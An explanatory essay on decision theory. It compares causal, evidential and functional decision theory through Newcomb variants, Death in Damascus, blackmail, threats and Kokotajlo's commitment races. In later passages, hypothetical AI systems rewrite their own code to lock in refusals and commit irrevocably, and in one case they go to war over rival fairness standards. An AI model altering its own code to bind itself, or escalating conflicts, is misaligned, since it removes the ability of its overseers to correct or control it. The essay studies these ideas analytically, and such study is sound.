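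Newcomb's Revenge is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because the payment depends on what the player would do in a different problem. Schwarz doesn't see why it is any less fair than Newcomb's problem, since each demon favours people with a certain disposition. One difference is that a player could earn the million in Newcomb's problem by being someone who takes one box, whereas nothing she could do in Newcomb's Revenge would earn it. But causal theorists deny that anyone already facing the boxes in Newcomb's problem can earn the million that way. So the two sides have to settle their disagreement about Newcomb's problem before they can agree on whether it is the fairer of the two.

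FDT's defenders have a better reply to this case. If the predictors never make mistakes, someone who faces each problem once earns $1,001,000 in total as a one-boxer and $1,002,000 as a two-boxer. One-boxing is therefore more profitable only if the original problem is at least slightly more common than Newcomb's Revenge. An FDT agent who knew how common each problem was could take this into account, because the vengeful demon's prediction also depends on what her decision function returns in Newcomb's problem. If vengeful demons were common enough, she would take both boxes in the original as well, whereas Carl takes both no matter how rare they are. Fiona loses out only if the demons are more common than she thinks, or if she happens to meet one even though they are rare.

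### Which problems do agents actually face?

A reader of Schwarz's post argues that vengeful demons are rare, while people constantly judge each other's character to decide whom to trust. Someone who can be relied on gets more opportunities. The reader cites Soares's claim that Newcomb-like problems are the norm.

Schwarz replies that this may be true if people care only about money, pleasure or time in prison. Real people also care about each other, their integrity and their reputations, so what looks like a prisoner's dilemma in dollars may not be one when we count everything they want. Agents who care about such things can behave well while following CDT.

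FDT agents can also do better in groups. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, each of ten people can pay $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten vote. If they all know that everyone follows CDT, and none of them already expects the other nine to vote, nobody votes and each ends up with nothing. Ten FDT agents recognise that they all reason the same way, so they vote, and each ends up $999,000 richer. But the CDT agents do worse only because of what they initially expect of each other. If each expected the other nine to vote, each would gain by voting, and all ten would do as well as the FDT agents.

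A more awkward case for CDT came up in the comments on Schwarz's first essay. In it, three autopilots fly a plane by majority vote. Each one's output can matter only if something has gone wrong with the others, in which case the plane should land early. An autopilot that follows CDT would therefore choose to land early, and if all three do so, the plane never completes an ordinary flight. Schwarz thought the details needed more work, but he found a version with three human pilots "perplexing" and noted that it would be fairly easy to set up. He doesn't think the case helps FDT much, though, because flying requires precise responses to what the instruments show now, and an FDT agent evaluates its options by imagining situations in which the instruments might have shown something else.

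*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares the theories in a setting where natural selection rewards whatever leaves more descendants. This kind of test is less impartial than it may seem, because the winner depends on which games the population plays. FDT agents should do well if they mostly meet twins and honest predictors, but they might not if they mostly meet demons that punish them for following FDT.

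### Meeting Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper popularized a case in which CDT agents seem to lose even though no predictor rewards irrationality. Death meets a man in Damascus and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death, who predicts perfectly, has already written down where the man, Carl, will be. Carl can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, which costs $1,000. He values survival at $1,000,000.

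| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Carl stays | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Carl flees | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Let p be the probability Carl assigns to Death going to Damascus. Staying is then worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 to him, and fleeing is worth p × $1,000,000 − $1,000. Becoming sure of either plan keeps giving him a reason to switch to the other. If he is sure he will stay, he expects Death in Damascus, so fleeing looks $999,000 better. If he is sure he will flee, he expects Death in Aleppo, so staying looks $1,001,000 better.

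Joyce proposes that Carl revise his beliefs gradually until neither option looks better. This happens when p = 0.5005, where both are worth $499,500. Since Death always goes where Carl goes, Carl must then be 50.05% confident that he will stay and 49.95% confident that he will flee. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that he decides by a mental coin toss with those odds. The toss feels random to Carl, but Death has foreseen it, so Carl dies either way. He also wastes $1,000 nearly half the time, or $499.50 on average.

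Fiona reasons that if her decision function returns "stay", she will die in Damascus, and if it returns "flee", she will die in Aleppo and be $1,000 poorer. So she stays and saves the $1,000.

Ahmed made the case harder for causal theorists by adding a coin that even Death can't predict. Carl can buy it for $1, and letting it decide where he goes would give him a 50% chance of surviving. But at his balance point he values each city at $499,500, so choosing between them at random looks no better to him than choosing either one. After subtracting the $1, he values the toss at $499,499 and declines. Fiona also values the toss at $499,499, since it gives her half a million dollars' worth of survival for $1 and an average travel cost of $500. But she values going without it at $0, so she buys the coin.

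Causal theorists disagree about what CDT implies here. According to Levinstein and Soares, Joyce thinks that once Carl's beliefs have settled, he may do anything he likes, including tossing a coin with any odds. Frank Arntzenius thinks that in such cases CDT determines only what Carl should believe about his choice, not which acts are rational. Levinstein and Soares allow that some other version of CDT might recommend buying the coin. They therefore put more weight on Death on Olympus, their case in which causal dominance rules out the best option.

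Other causal theorists accept the verdict. Gibbard and Harper say that whatever the man does, he will have reason to wish he had done something else, and they blame the situation for this. Schwarz says most causal theorists wouldn't agree that CDT gets Ahmed's case wrong. They can argue that Death is already in one of the two cities, and Carl doesn't know which. Nothing he does will move Death, so simply picking a city gives him about as good a chance of avoiding Death as tossing a coin.

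That reasoning is hard to accept, because Carl also knows that if he picks a city without the coin, he will certainly die there. Chloe's complaint about unequal circumstances doesn't help him much either. If we look only at occasions when Death is in Damascus, everyone who declined the coin dies, while about half of those who used it survive. The same is true when Death is in Aleppo. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, two-boxers earn $1,000 more than one-boxers once we hold the contents of the box fixed. Ahmed's coin is therefore a stronger objection to CDT than Newcomb's problem. But it doesn't favour FDT over EDT, because Eve buys the coin too.

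### A father who may have followed FDT

Schwarz also gives a case where he thinks FDT agents clearly do worse. A man is deciding whether to have a child. He is certain that having one would make his life miserable, but he would rather have a miserable life than none. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might well never have been born. FDT therefore tells him to have a child.

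Suppose he values a good life at 100, a miserable one at 60, and never existing at 0. He thinks there is a 50% chance that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommends having a child, he exists and is miserable, which is worth 60. If it recommends against, there is a 50% chance that he doesn't exist and a 50% chance that he has a good life, an average of 50. An FDT agent therefore has the child and gets 60. A CDT agent who believes the same things about his father doesn't have a child and gets 100.

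Some of FDT's defenders say the story contradicts itself. One commenter on Schwarz's essay argues that the father would have had the same reason to have a child only if his own father had faced the same choice, and so on back through the generations. The first man in the line would have had no such reason, so he would have remained childless and the line would have ended. Another commenter says that the father's existence didn't depend on his own choice in the way that the son's does, so their decisions aren't linked.

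Schwarz answers that he never said the father faced the same choice, only that the son has reason to believe he did. This seems to be enough to avoid a contradiction. If each man in the line has the same evidence about his own father, each gives the same input to the same decision function, even if the first man's belief is false, so they can all have children for the same reason.

A different commenter has a better objection: the case gives the two theories different problems. An FDT agent's decision is linked to his father's, so he risks never being born if he decides against having a child, while a CDT agent whose father followed FDT runs no such risk. If we match sons with fathers who follow the same theory, as in the proposed game that punishes acting like Carl, the CDT agent's advantage disappears. Half of the CDT fathers would have faced the choice and remained childless. With the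 same numbers, CDT sons would average 50, counting those never born, compared with 60 for FDT sons.

This defence relies on counting people who never exist as having done badly. Schwarz is right that among the people who do exist, the CDT agents are happier.

Another case, which Schwarz developed from a commenter's suggestion, avoids this difficulty. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday, she asks him to give $9 back, and convinces him of the following story. Before paying him, she worked out whether someone following FDT in his position would return the money. She concluded that they would, and this amused her so much that she paid him $20. Otherwise she would have paid only $10.

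If Fred follows FDT, he compares keeping $11 with having received only $10, so he returns the $9. If he follows CDT, he keeps the whole $20 and benefits from FDT's recommendation without acting on it. Alice didn't investigate which theory Fred follows, so she isn't punishing anyone for following FDT.

A defender of FDT can reply that no output of Fred's function would have let him keep $20 as an FDT agent. If FDT had said to keep the money, Alice would have paid him $10. A CDT agent in the same position had a better option. This may be true, but Chloe says much the same about Erica.

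### Which losses count against a theory?

Schwarz distinguishes two ways of measuring success. One is to put followers of different theories in the same situation and see who does better. By this measure, CDT agents beat FDT agents whenever a blackmailer has already made a demand or a million dollars is already visible in a transparent box. The other measure also counts how often agents get into good and bad situations, and here FDT agents often do better because they find fewer empty boxes and receive fewer demands. Schwarz thinks the first measure is a better test of a theory of rational choice, though he admits he can't prove it.

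MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares shift between measures of how well an agent does: sometimes her earnings over time, sometimes her average if she faced the same problem repeatedly, and sometimes how she would do in other possible worlds. He adds that even the argument about the beloved daughter depends on what the parent knows. A parent who doesn't know what is in box B would hope that the daughter takes only that box, but one who can see inside would hope that she takes both, whether box B is full or empty.

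Adelstein argues that each theory's agents do best by that theory's own measure. FDT agents get the most utility if we count whatever depends on their decision function, CDT agents if we count only what their acts cause, and EDT agents if we go by what their acts are evidence for. Supporters of any theory can therefore say that its agents end up better off, but they have to assume that its measure is the right one.

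One of his examples is weaker than the rest. He says EDT agents tend to be healthier in the smoking lesion problem because they are less likely to smoke. People who abstain are healthier on average than smokers. But if EDT agents abstain whether or not they have the lesion, they will have it as often as anyone else, so following EDT won't make them healthier.

FDT's defenders make a similar distinction when averages count against the theory. Levinstein and Soares discuss Joyce's Murder Lesion problem, in which an agent can shoot at a tyrant. Hitting him is worth 10, missing him is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. Twenty percent of people have a brain lesion that makes them bold but gives them shaky hands. Of the people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Only 10% of the others shoot, and they always hit. Two-thirds of those who shoot therefore have the lesion, and shooters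 average about −17.

Levinstein and Soares work through a version in which the lesion sometimes makes people shoot or abstain automatically, whatever FDT recommends. When FDT does determine what happens, the chance of a lesion is still 20%, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. They conclude that FDT should recommend shooting. They say that if shooters still do worse on average, the cause is outside FDT's control.

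This defence is reasonable, but causal theorists say the same about the contents of box B. Everyone excuses losses that come from an agent's circumstances and blames a theory only for losses that come from her choice. Causal and functional decision theorists disagree about whether the predictor's note is part of her circumstances or depends on her choice, so comparing earnings in Newcomb's problem can't settle the question.

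In his comments on MacAskill's critique, Abram Demski proposes a more precise measure, a policy's expected utility under the agent's prior probabilities. But causal theorists can accept his ranking of policies, as they can in the bomb case, and still deny that it determines which act is rational once the agent has observed its situation.

Schwarz suggests what is probably the most neutral comparison, in which an engineer decides what kind of agent to build. The engineer chooses before any predictor has studied the agent, so the choice causes nearly everything that correlates with it. Engineers who follow CDT, EDT and FDT would therefore usually agree on which design will earn the most in a given environment. If Newcomb's predictors are common and vengeful demons are rare, all of them would build an agent that takes one box. They would still disagree in a few cases, such as when the agent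 might meet a twin that someone else built independently. Because this comparison ranks designs rather than acts, it doesn't by itself show that someone facing the boxes should act as the best design would. To reach that conclusion, FDT's defenders also need the premise that it is always rational to act on a disposition that is good to have, a premise MacAskill and Adelstein reject.

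## Why does an FDT agent refuse to pay a blackmailer?

An FDT agent refuses to pay a blackmailer even if she has made no prior commitment to refuse. Once a demand has arrived, refusing usually leaves the victim worse off than paying, so a rational victim seems certain to pay, and blackmailers can count on it. An engineer whose agent was likely to meet blackmailers would want it to refuse their demands, and would want them to know this in advance.

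### Why threats are hard to believe

A threat is a conditional promise to harm someone, made to influence her by someone who would rather not carry it out. Suppose a man tells his business partner that he will burn down their shop unless she gives him $1,000. If she refuses, he gains nothing by burning it and loses his half. If she knows he is rational and cares only about money, she expects him to back down, so she keeps her $1,000. When agents know each other to be rational, a threat isn't credible if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off.

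The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people make such positions believable. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. This works only if the buyer can't get out of the bet and the seller can see that he can't. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls watching negotiators use this idea while he worked on the Marshall Plan.

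Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, lists three ways to make a threat credible: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk. Looking unhinged can also help. Schelling observes that a man who threatens to stab himself on someone's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

The victim of a threat has the same difficulty. She may announce that she would never pay, but if refusing would hurt her more than paying, a blackmailer who knows she is rational won't believe her. Schwarz calls it standard lore among decision theorists that someone in this position would be better off being known as irrational.

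### A program that nobody can stop

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that, once started, will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and even she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts perfectly whether the agent would pay on receiving her blackmail letter, and starts the program only if she predicts payment.

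The blackmailer has given up the power to stop the program. This binds her in just the way Schelling describes, so the agent can't hope that she will relent. It also exposes her to a loss of $1,000,000, so she is careful about whom she blackmails.

When the letter arrives, Carl, who follows CDT, and Eve, who follows EDT, each pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer targets them because she predicts that they will pay. Both would have preferred to commit to refusing before she made her prediction. If they had expected her, they would have paid up to $1,000 to do so, since her letter costs them that much.

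Fiona, who follows FDT, sets the node for what her decision function returns on receiving the letter, and compares two outputs:

- "Pay": the blackmailer foresees payment and starts the program, and Fiona loses $1,000.
- "Refuse": the blackmailer foresees refusal and leaves the program alone, and Fiona loses nothing.

The FDT agent therefore refuses. She makes this comparison even after receiving the letter, because she doesn't condition on having received it. A perfect predictor never sends her the letter, so she never has to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an FDT agent who did receive one wouldn't want to switch temporarily to CDT, because she thinks an algorithm that made such exceptions would attract more blackmailers.

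Fiona refuses because, as in Bomb, she doesn't condition on what she has seen, and this doesn't require acausal reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein, who devised an earlier version of the case, point out that a CDT agent who chose a whole policy in advance would also refuse.

### How accurate must the blackmailer be?

Real blackmailers make mistakes. Let e be the probability that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from someone who would refuse, and suppose that she always blackmails people who would pay. The average losses are then:

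- Pay: $1,000
- Refuse: e × $1,000,000

Refusing is better only if e is below 0.1%. If e is 0.09%, refusing loses $900 on average, so Fiona refuses. If it is 0.11%, refusing loses $1,100, so she pays. Yudkowsky and Soares write that she pays at an error rate of 0.011%, but they presumably meant 0.11%, because by their own method refusing at 0.011% would lose only $110 on average, and she should refuse.

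| Chance of wrongly expecting payment (e) | Average loss of someone who always pays | Average loss of someone who always refuses | What Fiona does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $0 | Refuses |
| 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 | Refuses |
| 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 | Pays |
| 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 | Pays |

A timid blackmailer might also leave alone some people who would have paid. If she blackmails a payer with probability h, paying loses h × $1,000 on average. Fiona then refuses only if h is more than 1,000 times e, meaning that someone who would pay is over 1,000 times as likely to get the letter as someone who would refuse.

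This condition is demanding for a human blackmailer, especially because only accuracy that comes from modelling the victim's reasoning counts under FDT, not accuracy that comes from, for example, noticing her expensive clothes. The claim that FDT agents don't pay blackmailers is therefore misleading unless it is limited to blackmailers who understand them extremely well.

The blackmailer earns $1,000 from each victim who pays and loses $1,000,000 on each who refuses, so one refusal wipes out the profit from 1,000 payments. If half of her possible victims would refuse and she always blackmails the others, she makes money only if e is below 0.1%, the same threshold as Fiona's. If only one in ten would refuse, she can make money with an error rate of up to 0.9%. With an error rate of 0.5%, she would then make money, and Fiona would pay her.

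### Paying for good news

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with XOR blackmail, named after the logician's term for "exactly one of these is true". An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. If exactly one of two things holds, it sends her a letter asking for $1,000: either there are no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she won't. The letter explains all this.

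Although the letter asks for money, it contains no threat, because the predictor can't put termites in the house or take them out.

Eve pays anyway. Given that she has the letter, there are certainly no termites if she pays, so she loses only $1,000, and there certainly are termites if she refuses, so she loses $1,000,000. The tickle defence doesn't change this, because she pays even if she knows everything about her own motives. She refuses only if she is already certain that she will refuse. Anyone who can predict her can therefore get money out of her by sending well-chosen good news.

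Carl refuses because paying has no effect on termites. Fiona refuses too, but her reasoning is different. She thinks that her decision function affects whether the letter comes. If t is the chance of termites, her average losses are:

- Pay: t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000
- Refuse: t × $1,000,000

An agent who would pay gets the letter whenever her house is sound, and pays $1,000 each time. An agent who would refuse gets it only when she has termites, which she would have had anyway. Refusing therefore saves (1 − t) × $1,000 on average, where t is the probability of termites. In the version by Soares and Fallenstein, an AI system trades on the stock market and faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The letter asks for $100 million. A system that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one that would refuse.

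Carl and Fiona also disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose both have termites and have received the letter. Carl says that if he had paid, he would still have received the letter and would be $1,000 poorer. But then the letter would be false, even though the predictor never errs. Fiona says that if she had been going to pay, no letter would have come.

| | Mechanical blackmail, perfect predictor | XOR blackmail |
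|---|---|---|
| EDT | Pay | Pay |
| CDT | Pay | Refuse |
| FDT | Refuse | Refuse |

XOR blackmail is a good test of whether acausal reasoning requires an agent to choose actions because they would be good news. Fiona, the FDT agent, treats the letter as something that depends on her decision, like the prediction in Newcomb's problem, but she treats the termites as something her decision can't affect, like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem.

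### When the demand is one dollar

Schwarz thinks that refusing can be insane. In his version, someone can keep an indiscretion that would ruin him secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. FDT advises him to refuse because someone who refuses probably wouldn't have been blackmailed. Schwarz can't see why this matters to a person who already has been, since for him "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

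He later stipulated that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so even a committed follower of FDT could receive a demand. He also stipulated that the victim is certain he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't discourage later blackmailers.

The small sum makes the case vivid, but it also makes FDT less likely to recommend refusing. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer always approaches people who would pay, an FDT agent refuses to hand over $1 only if e is below one in a million, and she pays any blackmailer who is less accurate. Schwarz can stipulate a blackmailer who is accurate enough, and FDT then gives the advice he objects to. But hardly anyone has met such a blackmailer, so paying may seem obviously right because we are imagining an ordinary one.

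A commenter on Schwarz's essay quotes a reply by the LessWrong user dxu, who says that the story never specifies whether the person receiving the demand is real or hypothetical. On this view, the answer depends on what the victim decides. If he pays, he is almost certainly real, and if he refuses, he is probably only a possibility that the blackmailer considered and rejected. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. He thinks he can see what dxu means, but he finds no argument in the reply that this idea should affect a rational choice.

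He is right that Fiona's comparison gives most of the weight to cases in which no letter arrives, and dxu's reply describes this colourfully. Someone who doubts that the comparison should guide a person holding the letter will also doubt that dxu's description should.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that Fiona refuses the blackmailer for the same reason she leaves the $1,000 behind when both boxes are transparent. But if a letter arrives, she is more like the agent who sees the bomb in MacAskill's case, because her disposition to refuse has not benefited her. Paying the blackmailer corresponds to paying $100 for the right-hand box.

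Yet refusing a blackmailer sounds admirable, while taking the box with the bomb sounds mad, most likely because we resent blackmailers and want to discourage them. Schwarz stipulates that the case won't recur, so refusing can't discourage future blackmail. Resentment may still give a victim a reason to refuse, but it would give a CDT agent the same reason.

### How a CDT agent can refuse

Carl, a CDT agent, pays in mechanical blackmail because he has no prior commitment to refuse, no audience and no feelings about blackmailers. A CDT agent with any of these might refuse, though each has a drawback.

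Carl could bind himself early by betting a friend $2,000,000 that he will never pay a blackmailer. Paying would then cost him $2,001,000, so he would rather let the secret come out, and a blackmailer who knows about the bet would leave him alone. But Schelling warns that people can often renegotiate such contracts. If the letter did come, Carl could offer his friend $1,000 to cancel the bet. She would gain by accepting, because otherwise he would refuse to pay the blackmailer and she would win nothing. A blackmailer who foresees this deal will still send the letter.

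Carl therefore needs someone who can't be reached in time or who has a reputation for never renegotiating. He could also give a trustee control of his money with strict instructions, or make himself unreachable for a day at a time. Schelling notes that being unable to receive messages can be an advantage in bargaining, as long as the other side knows it. All these methods take planning and leave Carl unable to pay even when paying would be sensible.

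They also have to be in place before the blackmailer makes her prediction. Soares and Fallenstein show how much this matters with a case they call retro blackmail:

1. A researcher obtains the original source code of a wealthy AI system.
2. The system, which knows this, gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it would never pay.
3. The researcher works out from the original code what the system will have done, and releases a virus only if confident that it will pay.
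4. The virus costs each of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million.

A system that follows CDT doesn't rewrite itself to refuse payment, because nothing it does now can change the original code or what the researcher infers from it. If the virus is coming anyway, being able to pay saves $50 million. The researcher foresees this reasoning, releases the virus and collects the money. A system that was sure the virus was coming would even give $49 million to stop someone from rewriting it to refuse. An earlier chance to rewrite itself wouldn't help, because the same argument applies at any time after the original code exists.

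An FDT system reasons that the researcher's prediction reflects the conclusion it is now reaching. If it concludes that it should refuse, the researcher will have foreseen this, and there will be no virus. A system can resist ordinary mechanical blackmail just by choosing a whole policy, but to resist retro blackmail it must also take the disputed acausal step of treating its choice as settling what an earlier prediction of it contains. Few human victims face anything like this, since nobody has a copy of a person's original source code to base a prediction on.

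Carl might instead protect his reputation. In another of Schelling's examples, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen can, because it has future cases to think of. A celebrity who expects many blackmailers has a similar reason to refuse the first of them. But Schelling points out that someone can stake a reputation only if other people will learn both what was demanded and what happened. A blackmail victim who pays does so to keep anyone from finding out. Other blackmailers may never learn that she gave in, so she has little reputation to lose by paying. Reputation also gives no reason to refuse a last demand, which is the kind Schwarz describes.

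Schwarz prefers to change what the agent wants. In his example, a man called Donald is so proud that he would rather bring down his blackmailer along with himself than submit to her. CDT then recommends refusing, because refusing gets Donald more of what he cares about. Schwarz says that CDT agents with a vengeful streak rarely get blackmailed either. He thinks evolution may have led us to refuse blackmail, and to cooperate with each other, by shaping our desires rather than our decision theory.

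Pride has to be very strong to make Carl refuse in mechanical blackmail. Refusing costs him $999,000 more than paying, so he must value not giving in at more than that. A man who was only irritated would pay and feel humiliated as well. Pride is also indiscriminate. Fiona pays if the blackmailer's error rate is 1%, because refusing would lose her $10,000 on average. A man proud enough to refuse a perfect predictor would refuse this blackmailer too, and anyone else whose demand offends him, including threateners who would have struck whatever he was going to do.

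Yudkowsky and Soares could object that Carl's pride changes the problem. They use dollars to stand for everything an agent cares about, so a man who values defiance at $999,000 isn't facing the choice they describe. This is a fair point about what CDT recommends to an agent with the preferences they describe. It doesn't count against Schwarz's claim that people can resist blackmail without FDT, because Schwarz is free to design an agent with different preferences.

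### Is Fiona committed to anything?

Yudkowsky and Soares often say that FDT agents act as they would have precommitted to act. They present this as an advantage because Fiona saves the expense of contracts and trustees and doesn't have to anticipate the blackmail.

Fiona hasn't made a commitment in Schelling's sense because, unlike his house buyer, she has done nothing to make giving in worse for her. If she refuses, she does so because she still thinks refusing is the better choice. The phrase "as she would have precommitted" describes the act FDT recommends, but gives her no extra reason to perform it. Someone who thinks a good disposition can produce an irrational act will think Fiona should pay once she has the letter.

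The rule "act as you would have precommitted" also doesn't specify which decision theory the agent would have used to precommit. Just before an ordinary blackmailer makes her prediction, a CDT agent and an FDT agent would both bind themselves to refusing. In retro blackmail, a CDT agent would decline to bind itself at any time in its existence, so a CDT agent following this rule would pay and an FDT agent following it would refuse. The rule can't define FDT, because we would need to know what FDT recommends before we could apply it.

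A causal theorist could resolve today to follow the advice from now on. If her resolutions hold, this one will cause future blackmailers to avoid her, so making it is rational under CDT. But, as in the toxin puzzle, she would later have to do something she still thinks is irrational. Fiona has no such conflict, which may make her easier to predict.

Refusing deters blackmail only if the blackmailer can tell that the agent will refuse. Claiming to follow FDT isn't enough, because a CDT agent who wanted to deter blackmailers would have reason to claim the same thing. Schelling imagines a culture in which everybody treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, so saying them makes an offer final. Strangers wouldn't treat "I follow FDT" that way. In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer reads Fiona's mind perfectly, so she doesn't have to convince anyone. If the blackmailer couldn't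 distinguish her from a CDT agent making the same claim, refusing wouldn't reduce her chance of getting the letter, and under FDT she would pay.

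## When does a policy of ignoring threats fail?

Ignoring threats, as FDT agents are often said to do, protects an agent only if the threatener would have acted differently had the agent's policy been different. The agent also has to be able to tell a threat from a trade, a warning or a hard bargain. And two agents who both refuse to be bullied can ruin each other if they disagree about what counts as bullying.

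### Threateners who pay no attention

Fiona, the FDT agent, refuses a blackmailer who predicts her very accurately and pays one who doesn't. Some threateners don't try to predict anyone. Suppose a gang burns down every shop whose owner won't pay $1,000, and never considers who is likely to pay. The gang will come whatever Fiona's decision function returns. If she refused, she would lose the shop and deter nobody, so FDT recommends paying.

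It is harder to say what the target should do about a threatener who would have left her alone if he had known her policy in time. This case came up in the comments on DiGiovanni (2026), *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda*, a research plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies conflict between AI systems. One commenter argued that it doesn't matter if others commit first, because no rational agent would commit to threatening someone with the right policy. DiGiovanni replied that a threatener may have committed when he still expected his target to give in. If he can no longer back out, her refusal comes too late to deter him.

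FDT's recommendation here depends on how Bob formed his expectation. If he tried to follow Fiona's reasoning and made a mistake, his action still depended partly on her decision function. If he only knew how most people behave, he is like the gang. DiGiovanni thinks it is debatable whether FDT, as usually defined, would always recommend that she refuse.

### What would have happened anyway?

A threatener would rather not carry out the harm. To recognize a threat, Fiona therefore needs to know the baseline, which is what the other person would have done if they had no hope of influencing her.

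| What Fiona hears | What would happen if nothing could influence her | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay me $1,000 or I'll burn down our shop." | The speaker would leave the shop alone | Threat |
| "Pay me $1,000 and I'll paint our shop." | The speaker would leave the shop unpainted | Trade |
| "Mend the wiring or our shop will burn down." | The shop would burn down | Warning |
| "Pay your rent or I'll evict you." | The landlord would let the room to someone else | Trade |

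The first two demands differ only in their baselines, since in each case $1,000 buys Fiona the better of two shops. The rent example comes from a comment on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. According to the comment, agents like Fiona pay rent because the landlord wants the room for a paying tenant and would evict them even if eviction had no value as a threat.

People can also manufacture baselines by giving themselves a real incentive to do what they threaten. Suppose a factory owner asks a fisher for $1,000 not to dump waste in the river. If dumping saves him $600, he would do it anyway, so the payment is a trade. But he may have chosen a process that makes dumping profitable because he expected fishers to pay him not to dump.

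The same comment makes this point with boulders. An agent should swerve to avoid a natural boulder, but not to avoid someone who turned himself into one because he expected her to swerve. She therefore has to know where the boulder came from, which she can't learn from its present behaviour.

Hard bargains are even more difficult. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines a town with one used car for sale and one buyer. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, so a sale creates $3,000 of value. The buyer says she will pay $5,300 and no more. This can accurately be described as an offer or a threat, depending on the baseline. If the baseline is no sale, she is offering the seller a $300 gain. If the baseline is an even split, at a price of $6,500, she is threatening to destroy his $1,500 gain unless he gives up $1,200 of it.

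In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide $10, and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A CDT responder accepts $1 because it is better than nothing. A responder who follows a theory like FDT can do much better against a CDT proposer who predicts her perfectly. Her best policy is to reject anything below $9, and the proposer, who can't change this policy, offers $9. It is equally fair to describe her as refusing low offers or as extorting $9 by threatening to destroy the $10.

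FDT's formula doesn't include a baseline, so each agent has to supply her own. This gives agents a reason to adopt baselines that favour them. If an agent's baseline is too demanding, she will treat ordinary offers as threats and miss out on good deals. She will accept threats as trades if it is too modest.

### A race to commit

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what can happen between two agents who both reason like this. Its main example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. Suppose Fiona's opponent, Felix, also follows FDT. The payoffs below, with Fiona's first, come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026).

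| | Felix dares | Felix swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Fiona dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Fiona swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If Fiona visibly throws out her steering wheel, Felix can get 1 by swerving or −9 by daring. If he simply responds to her commitment, he swerves and she gets 5. Their payoffs would have been reversed if he had thrown out his wheel first, so each gains by committing first.

Felix can defend himself with a policy of daring whatever Fiona has done to her car. If she foresees this, she keeps her steering wheel and swerves. The same policy protects an FDT agent from blackmail, and it works as well here unless Fiona adopts it too. If each ignores the other's commitment, they crash and get −9 each.

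Choosing whether to be stubborn is itself a game of chicken. A stubborn driver gets 5 against one who yields, two drivers who yield can both swerve and get 3 each, and two stubborn drivers crash. Choosing a policy instead of an act therefore doesn't remove the problem.

Kokotajlo stresses that who commits "first" depends on how much each agent has learned about the other when she commits, not on clock time. If Fiona works out that Felix will dare, she has a reason to swerve. If she commits before thinking about him, he may work out that she will dare and swerve instead. So both have a reason to commit while they know very little, although both would be better off if they thought for longer.

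Even well-intentioned agents can end up in conflict if they disagree about what counts as bullying. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to resist and punish bullies. One counts as bullying any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose they are dividing 100 tons of fuel, and the first can use at most 50 tons while the second can use all of it. The Nash solution gives each 50 tons, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 33 and the second about 67. The first therefore demands 50 and the second 67, which adds up to more than 100, so each thinks the other is a bully and they go to war.

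One objection is that sensible agents would foresee the danger. Kokotajlo replies that agents have to commit early to gain the advantage, so they may do it before they are wise enough to see the danger. Another objection is that costly fights are rare among people. He answers that an AI system might bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by altering its own code. But he calls his claims "weakly held" and says he isn't certain the problem is big.

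Proposed solutions have been fragile. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) suggested that an agent could resist influence by not simulating her opponent until she had committed. Within days, its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" and then claimed only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

There may be no decision theory that always wins such races. A commenter on a later post by Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, imagines playing chicken against a rock that always goes straight. Any sane theory recommends swerving, so the rock gets 5. Two copies of an agent that follows an ideal theory should do equally well against each other, so with these payoffs each gets at most 3. The rock therefore does better against the ideal agent than the agent's own copy does.

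### Committing from ignorance

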